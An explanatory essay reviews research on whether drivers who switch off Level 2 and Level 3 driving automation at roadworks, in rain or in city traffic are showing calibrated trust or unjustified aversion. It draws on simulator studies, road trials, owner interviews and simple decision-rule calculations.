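# Drivers' reluctance to rely on automated driving in demanding conditions: calibrated trust or unjustified aversion

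## The driver as supervisor, and what calibrated trust means

Driving automation is software that steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches, not just for a moment in an emergency. In most cars sold to private buyers with this software, the driver still has to watch the road. Many of these drivers switch it off when driving gets hard, such as at roadworks, in city traffic, in heavy rain, or close to pedestrians or cyclists. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about when people rely on automation too much or too little, at first about pilots and factory operators and now also about drivers of recent cars.

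A driver is on a motorway at 100 km/h, and her car is steering and keeping its distance from the lorry ahead. A sign announces roadworks in 800 metres. There the lane bends left between cones, but the old white lines still run straight on beneath the new yellow ones. Two workers stand just behind the cones, about a metre from where the wing mirror will pass. The driver's hands are in her lap, which the system permits, and her eyes are on the road. Should she leave the automation on and watch it, or switch it off and steer through herself?

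Part of the answer depends on the driver's job, which is set by the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a person could drive). The levels describe what the person and the car each have to do, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 system can cover far more kinds of road than a Level 3 one.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), revised this September, describes partial automation, or Level 2, as support for steering and speed that needs continual supervision, with the driver intervening when necessary. A person using it is a supervising driver, who isn't steering or braking but must watch the road and step in when the automation errs. SAE defines the role by the system's design rather than by what the person is doing, so a driver who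 stops watching is still the driver but is neglecting the job. PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign, puts it more plainly: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged".

At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives and monitors the road within set limits. The person may read or watch a film but must take over after an alert or an obvious vehicle malfunction. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system drives within set limits without needing a human to take over. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the person's role as "You drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4.

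Most automated driving systems available to private buyers in late 2026 are Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is Level 2 even though it works on city streets as well as motorways. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, also Level 2, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on particular roads. Conditional automation (Level 3) has lost ground. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) until January 2026, when it dropped the system in favour of a forthcoming Level 2 one. Level 4 systems operate as driverless taxis in designated cities, and their passengers have no part in the driving. Waymo's are the best known.

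Product names are a poor guide to a car's level of automation. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* offers a simpler test, which is that a car has a Level 2 feature if it can follow a lane round a bend and adjust to the speed of the vehicle ahead at the same time. The article links confusion about this to a safety problem, since drivers who overrate the automation don't see why they must keep watching.

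### Where the system works, and who notices when it doesn't

Every system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for. The old Mercedes system had a narrow one. BlueCruise covers about 130,000 miles of divided highway in the United States. Tesla excludes hardly any roads from the domain of Full Self-Driving and leaves the driver to supervise on all of them, so drivers can't use the domain to judge which roads are difficult for the system. Even a narrow domain only describes what the engineers intended, and performance can still vary a good deal inside it.

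At Level 3 and above, the system has to detect when it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, such as when a clear motorway turns into a construction zone with a worker directing traffic by hand. Some Level 2 systems also do this. Super Cruise, for example, returns control to the driver or stops when conditions change. But at Level 2 the driver is not supposed to rely on it.

That is why the two kinds of takeover matter. A takeover is the driver's return to manual control, either on her own initiative or after a takeover request from the vehicle. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, published by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, describes both. A Level 3 feature may issue a request when the conditions it needs no longer hold or when it can no longer do the driving, and the driver can override it at any time. The association concedes that the request may never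 come after a mechanical failure unrelated to the feature.

The danger in the roadworks scene is that the software follows the old white line. It has detected no fault, so it sends no alert, and the car avoids the cones only if the driver notices and intervenes. At Level 2, the main safeguard is a driver who takes over without being prompted. Switching the system off before the cones therefore looks more like making the required intervention ten seconds early than refusing the technology, though whether it makes anyone safer is a separate question.

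### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the driver's sense that the system will help her get where she wants to go safely when the outcome is uncertain and she could be hurt. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the automation on and watching it less. People tend to confuse the two when they say that a driver who switches off the automation "doesn't trust the car".

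The separation comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call its definition of trust the most widely adopted in their field. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the roadworks example, the driver believes that the car wandered near some cones last month. This makes her uneasy, so she plans to take the wheel next time, and she does so at the next sign.

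According to Lee and See, workload, self-confidence, lack of time, and the effort of switching automation on can change reliance without changing trust. A driver may trust the automation completely and still switch it off because her exit is coming up. Another may distrust it and leave it on because he is exhausted. Reliance also comes in degrees. A driver who leaves the system on with both hands on the wheel and her foot over the brake is hardly relying on it, though she would count as a user in a log of when the system was active. Whether the system is on or off is therefore not enough evidence to infer confidence or aversion.

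A driver's readiness to take over is also separate from trust in the system. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a Level 3 car nearing unfamiliar roadworks that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. He glances up and says he is ready. His answer might reflect confidence in the car, politeness, or real ability to take the wheel, and there is no way to tell which from the exchange. Feng notes that a driver can willingly hand over the driving while being unable to take it back, or can distrust the system and still be fully able to step in.

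### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use it. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly, as when a driver reads a phone while a Level 2 system steers past road workers. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when a tired driver steers by hand down an empty, dry motorway where the system would have kept the lane more reliably.

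Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms. Suppose a warning system checks the road a thousand times and a real hazard is there once. If the system catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of the empty checks, it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so roughly one alarm in eleven is real. A driver who ignores the alarms is right that most of them are false, but she loses useful information, because a hazard is still about ninety times likelier than usual when the alarm sounds.

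They also use the term "abuse" to describe designers or managers automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to the human. The supervising driver's job fits that description well, because software takes over the steering, which keeps a person alert, and leaves the driver to watch.

Identifying misuse and disuse requires a benchmark for when people should rely on automation. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) propose a rational decision maker who relies on an aid when doing so brings the best balance of gains and losses, and ignores it otherwise. Their own experiments show how easy this benchmark can be to apply in a laboratory. Students viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid judged the same slides, but the students saw its verdict only after giving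 their own. Afterwards they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. This was disuse, because they knew both error rates and had coupons at stake.

The result reversed when participants saw the aid's answer first. They erred on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. The comparison is loose, because people would have made some of those mistakes without any aid and because answering a slide isn't the same as placing a bet. Still, deciding whether to switch on an automated driving system resembles placing the bet, and watching it steer resembles seeing the aid's answer first. If the pattern carries over to cars, the same driver could be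 too reluctant to switch the system on and too relaxed once it is running, though slides of terrain are weak evidence for this.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do. They plot trust against capability, so that trust on the diagonal is well calibrated. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads towards misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads towards disuse. A driver is near the diagonal if they relax a little where the lane markings are crisp and the system rarely drifts, and grip the wheel where it drifts often.

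Resolution is how much a driver's trust changes when the system's capability changes. If heavy spray hides the lane markings and the system steers much worse, but the driver's trust drops only from seven out of ten to six, her trust has poor resolution. It might still be right on average, because it is too low in the dry and too high in the wet, and then a single overall rating would make her look well calibrated.

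Specificity is the degree to which a driver's trust depends on the particular function, situation or moment rather than covering the whole system. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the car to keep its distance from the lorry but not to steer between cones. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it drops at the first roadworks sign and returns after the last cone.

This makes selective caution hard to interpret. A driver who switches the automation off only at roadworks may have trust with excellent specificity, or may have a groundless prejudice about roadworks. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by knowing how well the system performs at roadworks.

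People who are inclined to trust automation are not necessarily careless about monitoring it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest one possible explanation, which is that trusting people raise and lower their trust more readily.

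For these reasons, Walker and colleagues tell researchers to aim for calibrated trust rather than the highest level of trust. Work outside driving has moved the same way. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people about facial recognition and biometric payments, treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. It suggests moderate to high trust as a general target, to be read in context. For a car, the right level depends almost entirely on context, since moderate trust is far too much for a system that can't follow the cones.

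### When low trust is a mistake

Whether low trust is an error depends on what the system can do, what the driver can do, and what the driver could have known.

A rough calculation shows how the system's ability and the driver's combine. Let *s* be the chance that the automation makes a dangerous error on one pass through the roadworks, *m* the chance that the supervising driver fails to correct such an error in time, and *h* the chance that she makes a dangerous error when steering herself. If the errors are equally harmful, and she does no damage by intervening when she needn't, then leaving the system on is safer when

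*s* × *m* < *h*.

Suppose the system errs once in 100 passes and a driver steering for herself errs once in 5,000. If she catches 95% of the system's errors, the supervised car makes an uncaught error once in 2,000 passes, so she should steer. If she catches 99%, the rate falls to once in 10,000, so she should leave the system on. The numbers are invented, but they show that a driver can be right to switch off a decent system because she supervises badly, and that two drivers in identical cars can both be right to do opposite things. Comparing the software alone with a human alone would miss this. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the worth of the automated option, the manual one or both among the causes of bad choices. A supervising driver can also misjudge her own vigilance.

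She doesn't know any of these numbers, and unlike the students with their slides, she gets no tally of errors. She has only her experience, and Walker and colleagues argue that the useful measure of experience is the number of distinct situations a driver has met, not kilometres or hours. They describe a road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and distance, on ten drives over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations that the drivers had read about but never met disappeared from their understanding of the system. A year of easy motorway driving can therefore leave someone confident in the system but almost wholly ignorant of how it handles cones. Feng observes that experience also becomes outdated when a software update changes what the car can do.

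So a driver may switch off a system that would have got her past the workers more safely, and still have judged well on what she knew. Her caution would reduce safety without being a bias. It would be a bias if she had good evidence that the supervised system was safer and discounted it because a machine was steering. The workers bear much of the risk either way, and they had no say in the choice.

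Researchers and commentators disagree about whether most drivers' reluctance is calibrated trust or unjustified aversion. Some consider the caution rational, because the systems have limits and drivers can't hand over their duty to supervise. Others argue that drivers reject automation more than its performance warrants, or judge its errors more harshly than the same errors by a person, and give up safety as a result. Still others think the dispute concerns the wrong drivers, because people who trust the system too much and stop watching do more harm than those who switch it off.

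## What drivers do when the road gets difficult

All three views assume that drivers become more reluctant to rely on automation when driving gets hard. There is decent evidence for this, but it mixes stated reluctance with observed reluctance. Stated reluctance is what people tell a pollster or experimenter they would do, and observed reluctance is what they do with the controls of a car or simulator. The two can differ, partly because people who have never used the automation can only guess how they would react to it.

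### What people say they would do

In a Dutch survey of 1,038 drivers, 61% would not currently want to use a self-driving car, according to IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026). The motoring site ClubAlfa reported that PanelWizard ran the survey for OSW, a vehicle sales platform. Among drivers aged 60 and over, 76% had no confidence in using such a car, compared with 49% of those under 30. Respondents had more confidence in automated driving on motorways than in busy cities, though IO+ gives no figures for this difference.

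It is hard to know what these people were refusing. The Netherlands had just become the first European country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so some respondents may have pictured supervising a Tesla and others riding in a driverless taxi. Neither group would have been considering whether to leave the automation on for the next 800 metres. Most people answering such questions also have no experience to draw on. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one. Since only 5% say they have done so, nearly all of those who are uncomfortable must never have tried it.

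It is better to put drivers in a situation before asking them about it. *A Path towards Sustainable Vehicle Automation* (Tomasevic, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator study that did this at Monash University in Australia with 40 drivers aged 18 to 79. Each driver completed four short drives, two manual and two with conditional automation (Level 3). Every drive included one easy stretch and four harder events, and at each of these five points the simulator froze for ten seconds while the driver answered two questions. One was how willing they were to switch the automation on, or to take back control if it was already on, from 1 (very unwilling) to 4 (very willing). The other was how safe the situation felt, from 1 to 100.

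| Situation | Willingness to switch the automation on | Willingness to take back control |
|---|---|---|
| Free driving | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| Following a car 1.5 seconds ahead | 2.56 | 2.24 |
| Giving way at a junction | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Rain and fog | 2.29 | 2.96 |
| Oncoming car signalling to overtake | 1.99 | 2.88 |

In free driving most people were happy to let the car drive, and in every harder event they were significantly less so. But most of the averages for the hard events were fairly close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, which suggests that people were divided or lukewarm more than opposed. They were least willing in fog, where the driver can't see what is ahead, and with the oncoming car, where she can't tell whether it will really pull out. Tomasevic and colleagues suspect that uncertainty matters here as well as difficulty.

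The researchers had also told participants that the automation could handle every situation in the drives and that they only needed to stay alert for a takeover request. Participants were still reluctant to rely on it, perhaps because they didn't believe the briefing, or because they believed it but still wanted to drive.

Participants in the study by Tomasevic and colleagues rated the automated drives as slightly safer than the manual ones, by about three points out of 100, and the advantage was clearest when the car was following another closely. This seems at odds with the study's conclusion that people avoid automation in complex situations because they feel safer steering for themselves. Whoever was in control, participants felt much less safe in the hard events than in free driving, and rated rain and fog about 40 points lower. A frightening scene may make people want control even when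 they don't think the automation is handling it worse. Participants may also have been rating the fog and the traffic and hardly considering who was driving. They were asked about the situation, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right.

No one in this experiment switched automated driving on or off. A driver who says she is "willing" to take over in fog might still let the car drive.

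### Takeovers on a simulated motorway

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, recorded what 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving did in a car with conditional automation (Level 3). Each person drove the same 33 km of simulated motorway three times, for about 15 minutes each time. They could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove, although the researchers told them that they remained responsible for safety. They could take over whenever they thought it necessary.

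The sun shone on the first drive and the automation worked reliably. On the second, which Ebinger and colleagues call high risk, heavy rain cut visibility, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

A voice over the intercom asked drivers eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.72 on the low-risk drive and 3.77 on the high-risk one. A single question is a crude measure of trust, but two kinds of behaviour followed the same pattern. Drivers took over 1.32 times on average at low risk and 3.32 times at high risk. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the share of their gaze that went to the video instead of the driving fell from 42% to 27%.

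These changes are large, but it is hard to know what caused them because the rain, the drifting and the threatened loss of money all came together. The drifting matters most because it let drivers see the car steering badly. Someone who takes over after watching the car wander towards the next lane is responding to its performance, and might have done the same in sunshine. So the experiment is good evidence that drivers respond to signs of danger in general, but not that rain alone discourages them from relying on automation.

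All the participants also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues reply that this should have worked against their result, because people usually trust automation more as they use it. That is a fair answer about familiarity, but they had also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, and some may have been wary of a new version.

Drivers relied on the automation less in heavy rain than in sunshine, but they still relied on it. In the rain they took over about three times in a quarter of an hour, and between takeovers they spent more than a quarter of their time looking at a video, even though the car had drifted towards the lane marking. They weren't wholly relaxed on the sunny drive either, when the average driver took over at least once with nothing wrong. These counts don't measure how long each takeover lasted.

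The third drive tested how an outright failure affects trust. The car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. The timing made no clear difference. Trust dropped by about 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one.

The early group's drive continued long enough after the failures to show how trust recovered. Trust fell immediately after the first failure. It was rising again ten seconds after the second ended, kept rising over the next few ratings, and recovered fully before the end of the drive. Drivers watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to the video, and by the end they were monitoring about as much as at the start. Ebinger and colleagues treat the slow part of the recovery as a drawback, because drivers miss the benefits of automation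 until their trust returns. One could equally worry that trust recovered too quickly. The car had left its lane twice in a few minutes, and nobody had told the drivers that the fault was fixed, so they had only the smooth driving since then to judge by.

### Roadworks with automation that never fails

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tested whether people would still take over from a car that drove without error. At Purdue University, 16 people aged 19 to 31, 12 of them women, each completed one continuous drive through a simulated city. The easy stretches had little traffic, and pedestrians stayed on the pavement. On the difficult stretches, roadworks with animated workers forced vehicles to merge into the left lane. Participants were not told that the automation could complete the whole route without an error. They could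 switch it on and off as they liked, and they expected a $5 bonus if they finished without an accident or a traffic violation.

Jeevanandam and Jain describe the car as Level 3, but they told participants to pay attention and always be ready to take control to avoid an accident, as a driver supervising a Level 2 system must. Participants also had no film to watch. The results are therefore more relevant to partial automation than the Level 3 label suggests.

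At red lights and stop signs the simulation paused, and the driver rated her trust in the automation, her mental workload and the current risk of an accident, each from 0 to 100. Jeevanandam and Jain rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate model to each person. The model treats trust, perceived risk and workload in the same way, updating each once a second:

*x*(*k* + 1) = *a* *x*(*k*) + *b* *d*(*k*) + *c*

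Here *x*(*k*) is the level of trust (or risk, or workload) at second *k*, and *d* is 1 in the roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The inertia, *a*, is how much of the present level carries over into the next second. The roadworks raise or lower the level by *b* each second, and *c* is a steady drift that applies everywhere. Each driver has separate values of *a*, *b* and *c* for trust, risk and workload.

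A rule then keeps the automation on if the driver's trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one. The driver takes over only when none of these conditions holds, so a driver who distrusts the car will still leave the automation on if the road seems safe enough. The workload condition reflects the idea that busy drivers rely on the automation for help. Roadworks can therefore give a driver a reason to take over, by making her more anxious, and a reason to leave the automation on, by giving her more to do.

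Among the nine people whose ratings the model fitted well, the average value of *b* was negative for trust and positive for perceived risk and workload. This means that trust tended to fall, and perceived risk and workload to rise, in the roadworks, where the road narrowed and people were working on it. This is the most useful result for the present question because the automation made no mistakes there, so bad steering can't explain it.

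The model also separates the people whose switching depended on trust from those who responded to risk. Trust crossed its threshold for nine of the 16 people, perceived risk for five (including two of those nine), and workload for only one. Jeevanandam and Jain attribute the small role of workload to the lack of a second task, since watching the road alone may not have kept people busy enough. Perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest.

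How much to trust these results depends on how well the model fits, and it fits some people much better than others. Jeevanandam and Jain counted the fit to a person's ratings as good if the typical error was at most 0.1, or ten points on the original scale, for all three states. The model met this criterion for nine of the 16 people. For 13 of the 16, it was right about whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. It met both criteria for only seven.

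Even the 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If someone leaves the automation on for 90% of the drive, a model that always predicts "on" will be right 90% of the time without explaining the driver's choices. For two participants, the model was right every second without any of the three states crossing a threshold, which means they didn't switch at all in the stretch of driving the researchers analysed, even when they met the roadworks.

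Jeevanandam and Jain also ran a harder test with the seven people who had passed both earlier ones, fitting the model to the first half of a drive and using it to predict the second half. The predicted ratings stayed within the 0.1 limit for only one person. The on-off predictions were more than 80% right for four people, and 67%, 41% and 36% right for the other three. Tossing a coin every second would score about 50%. For one participant, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half from seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving, but with so few people it is hard to say whether that was more than luck. For now, the model seems more useful for thinking about how trust and reliance might change over time than for forecasting what a given driver will do.

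### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers, not any participant's, to show what the model implies about timing. Suppose a driver's perceived risk stays above her risk threshold and her workload stays below her workload threshold, so whether she uses the automation depends only on her trust. Her trust starts at 0.7, she keeps the automation on while her trust is above 0.6, and *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.01 and *c* = 0.014.

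On a clear road the driver's trust stays at 0.7, because 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.014 = 0.7. In the roadworks, her trust each second is 0.98 times its previous value plus 0.004, so it falls towards 0.2. It is 0.69 after one second, just above 0.6 after 11 seconds and about 0.592 after 12, so she takes over 12 seconds into the zone.

If the zone lasts 20 seconds, her trust has fallen to about 0.534 by the time she leaves it. It then climbs slowly back towards 0.7 and doesn't pass 0.6 until 26 seconds after the last cone. She has steered by hand for 34 seconds in all, only eight of them in the roadworks. Someone who looked only at where she was steering might conclude that she distrusts the automation on clear roads but is content with it in roadworks.

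So trust that changes slowly can make a driver late to take control and late to hand it back. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor temporal specificity. The length of the roadworks therefore also matters a good deal. If they had lasted ten seconds, she would have left the automation on throughout, even with the same doubts.

The example also shows two oddities in the model. Her trust recovers while she is steering for herself, even though the automation is doing nothing to restore it. This follows from the simplifying assumption that the three states develop in the same way whether the automation is on or off. Also, *d* stays at 0 until the car enters the zone, so the model cannot represent a driver who sees the sign, thinks about the cones and takes over in advance. This is a serious gap, since owners of these cars often describe doing that.

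### On public roads

Drivers can't be hurt in a simulator, and far fewer observations come from real traffic. In *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*, Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) had 38 people drive a 2016 Tesla on a 24 km loop north of Berlin, partly on motorway and partly on rural road. None had used a Level 2 system before. They could use the car's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, its cruise control alone, or neither. Two experimenters sat in the car and noted what each driver did in six intervals of about two minutes.

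On the motorway, drivers handed over both steering and speed in 76% of the intervals, speed alone in 19%, and neither in 5%. On the rural road, the figures were 63%, 24% and 13%. Reluctance was higher on the harder road, but much milder than one would expect from the surveys. Halama and colleagues mention a 2014 survey by Payre and colleagues in which 68% of drivers accepted Level 3 cars. Of those who did, 62% preferred to hand over control on motorways and only 29% in urban areas. The comparison is rough because a rural road isn't a city street. Still, people who had never used the system before that day handed over at least part of the driving in almost nine out of ten rural intervals.

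Part of the rural increase came from drivers who kept using the cruise control but took over the steering. This looks like functional specificity, and a record of only whether "the automation" was in use would not have shown it.

These figures may overstate how readily people use automation. The participants were keen on technology and may have volunteered because they wanted to try the car. Two researchers sat with them, ready to intervene if needed. A driver also counted as a user if she handed over control at least once in an interval, even if she took it back moments later. Drivers' choices may not fully explain the gap between the roads, because automation was available only where the situation permitted, which may have been less often on the rural road.

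The drivers' ratings during the trip were only loosely related to whether they handed over control. Handing over had a correlation of 0.25 with trust and 0.43 with usefulness. It was unrelated to mental workload, which also played only a small part at Purdue. People with more affinity for technology handed over more often and those who scored higher on neuroticism did so less, so some of what looks like a response to the road is due to differences between drivers.

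### The reasons owners give

Interviews with people who use these systems every day are the best source on why drivers switch them off, though they can't show how often. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed 35 American drivers with more than six months' experience of partial automation (Level 2). Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of two Tesla systems, the standard Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving.

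Drivers in both sets of interviews mention roadworks, often from experience. One told Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios that the car had started to drive through a construction area marked by a single cone. Another said that when cones directed traffic away from the painted lines, the car kept detecting the lines and trying to steer back to them. Both owners report the failure, or something close to it, that a driver would fear in the roadworks scene that opened the discussion.

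Others had not seen the automation fail but were thinking about the consequences if it did. They mentioned children running into the road near schools, cyclists appearing suddenly, and workers standing in the street. One said, "hitting a car is one story, hitting a human is another". Several mentioned that the law would hold them responsible for the car's mistakes, and some said they would feel responsible even if it didn't. A driver can have these concerns without believing the automation drives worse than she does.

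The interview questions may have helped to prompt these answers, because Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios asked people directly how they used the systems in places such as school zones and construction areas. They also chose not to count how many people gave each reason, so the interviews show that such reasons exist but not how common they are.

Their use of the word "disuse" also needs care, because it covers both disengagement, which means switching the system off for a moment because of the situation, and a lasting habit of avoiding it. They distinguish the two but worry that the momentary kind will build up into the lasting kind. The driver who took the wheel from a car heading into the roadworks did not show disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, since leaving the automation on would have been worse. Switching it off at every school might be disuse, but we can't tell from an interview.

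Drivers often switch off the automation for reasons that have little to do with fear. City drivers told Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios that cruise control was pointless with a traffic light on every block, because they had to keep turning it back on. Some took over because they found the car too slow at four-way stops and were embarrassed in front of other drivers, or because they were running late. The Tesla users also mentioned passengers' objections and their own enjoyment of driving. In a record of takeovers in cities, all of these would look like reluctance to trust the automation in demanding traffic.

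Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed enthusiasts recruited from Tesla forums and social media, of whom 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Even they switched the automation off in bad weather, on roads with missing or inconsistent lane markings, around construction and vulnerable road users, and, with FSD Beta, in heavy traffic. A general dislike of machines therefore can't be the whole explanation. They were not consistently cautious either, since Tesla users interviewed for a companion study described misuse, including sleeping at the wheel. The software they used is now several years old, so their complaints about particular manoeuvres may no longer apply.

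The drivers often switched the automation off before the car had done anything wrong, because they expected it to fail or didn't want to find out whether it would. They did the same on unfamiliar roads. One driver said they would leave FSD Beta off for the first few days in a new city to learn what the roads were like.

Several FSD Beta users drove by hand when they were tired, because watching the system demanded more attention than driving did. With ordinary cruise control on a motorway, a tired driver would perhaps be glad to let the car take over. Another user, who didn't mention tiredness, found FSD Beta annoying to use and said, "I don't want to babysit the car". These drivers didn't want to supervise the system, and ratings of trust would probably miss that reason for switching it off.

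Drivers may also distrust the system for longer after a failure than the simulator results suggest. After a Tesla braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on an open motorway for no visible reason, with cars behind it, its driver stopped using the system for about a month. The drivers in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues recovered their trust within minutes of a failure, but they were in a laboratory with no cars behind them.

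Nordhoff and De Winter also collected cases in which the car itself switched the automation off, in poor visibility, on curves, or because the system classified the driver as inattentive. A log that records only that the automation went off in the rain may therefore include shutoffs by the car as well as by the driver.

Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of the takeovers drivers chose to make may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. One user took over during a turn, but a passenger thought the car would have made it, though it looked scary. A driver who takes over before every set of cones never sees how the car would have handled them, so nobody can tell from her record of safe passes whether she prevented any accidents.

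## The view that the caution is rational

People who think it is rational for drivers to take control before demanding stretches of road base their case on timing. A Level 2 system can fail without warning, and the supervising driver then has to correct it. If failures are most likely at roadworks or at a junction full of cyclists, she will have to step in when driving is hardest and the car is already doing the wrong thing. She can avoid this by taking over on the plain stretch beforehand, so that she is settled by the time the road gets difficult. On this view, her caution is rational even though she can't show that it has ever prevented a crash.

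The argument applies only to difficult stretches of road. It does not justify a driver who never switches the automation on, or who steers by hand on an empty motorway because she dislikes the idea of a machine driving.

### The decision rule

Whether she should take over depends on the same comparison as in the earlier roadworks calculation, with new letters. Here *p_a* is the chance that the automation makes a dangerous error on one passage through the hard stretch, *s* is the chance that the supervising driver corrects it in time (not the automation's error rate, as before), and *p_h* is the chance that she crashes if she drives manually. If every uncorrected error ends in a crash, crashes are equally bad whoever is steering, and supervising takes as much effort as driving, relying on the automation is right when

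*p_a* × (1 − *s*) < *p_h*.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller criterion of the same kind, for any task in which a person or a machine has to detect a failure. It also accounts for false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and how common failures are. In a car, a false alarm might be the automation braking when there is no hazard, or the driver grabbing the wheel when the automation was working properly. The short rule leaves these factors out, but it is enough to show how the argument works.

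In an invented example, a driver steering for herself would crash at a junction with cyclists once in 100,000 passages, and as a supervisor she would catch 80% of the automation's dangerous errors. The break-even value of *p_a* is then 1 in 100,000 divided by 0.2, or 1 in 20,000. The table shows what follows from these numbers.

| Dangerous errors by the automation | Crashes per 100,000 passages, supervised | Crashes per 100,000 passages, unsupervised | Crashes per 100,000 passages, manual | Better choice for the driver |
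|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 1 | Take over |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Either |
| 5 in a million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Rely |

If the automation fails at 1 in 1,000 junctions, leaving it on is twenty times as dangerous as steering, even though most people would call a 99.9% success rate reliable. If it fails at only 5 in a million, the driver should rely on it even if she supervises it very badly, because the car crashes less often unsupervised than she does when steering.

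Taking over is justified only if the driver is safer driving than supervising the software, which in this example means she must be five times safer than the software alone. The caution is rational only if the software is much worse than she is at that junction, or if she is poor at intervening there when it fails.

### Why she can't learn the error rate by herself

A driver would need most of her driving life to estimate *p_a* by watching the automation closely and counting its errors, because the errors that matter are very rare.

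If the automation errs with probability *p* on each passage, and one passage doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* clean passages in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, a driver needs a clean run so long that a system with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

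For a rate of 1 in 20,000, the rule requires about 60,000 clean passages. A driver who passes through ten such junctions every day would need more than 16 years to reach that number, and the manufacturer would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

Shorter error-free runs are weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that errs once in 1,000 passages errs twenty times too often to be worth relying on, but it still has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 passages without an error. So a driver could go over three months without an error while using a system that she ought to switch off.

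The decision rule uses the expected error rate, so a driver can apply it without being 95% confident. But if she starts with no opinion, treating every error rate from zero to one as equally likely, she still needs about 20,000 clean passages to bring her expected rate down to 1 in 20,000. At ten passages a day, that takes about five and a half years.

Errors are much more informative than error-free passages. A system at the break-even rate has about a 1.5% chance of making any dangerous error in 300 passages. A driver who sees one in her first month therefore has good reason to think the true rate is higher. These odds roughly justify trust that builds slowly and collapses after one bad failure, even if it may look irrational.

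If experience teaches so little, the driver's decision depends mostly on her starting belief, and an optimist could defend hers in the same way. The difference in stakes favours the cautious driver. Suppose the system is either flawless or errs once in 1,000 passages, and she can't tell which. If she steers, her risk is 1 in 100,000 in both cases. If she relies on the system, her risk is zero in the good case and 20 in 100,000 in the bad one. Relying on it is therefore right only if she is more than 95% sure that it is flawless. A driver who is 90% sure should still steer, and her choice is sensible even if the system later proves perfect.

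If the system really is flawless, that caution exposes her and everyone who reasons as she does to an unnecessary risk at every junction.

She may also have better evidence than her own count of serious errors. Small mistakes, such as hesitating or drifting, are more common than dangerous ones and may indicate how good the system is. A large fleet could pass 60,000 junctions in a day, so published error rates for junctions like hers could settle the question without her counting errors herself. A cautious starting belief is easiest to defend when she has no figures she can trust for her situation.

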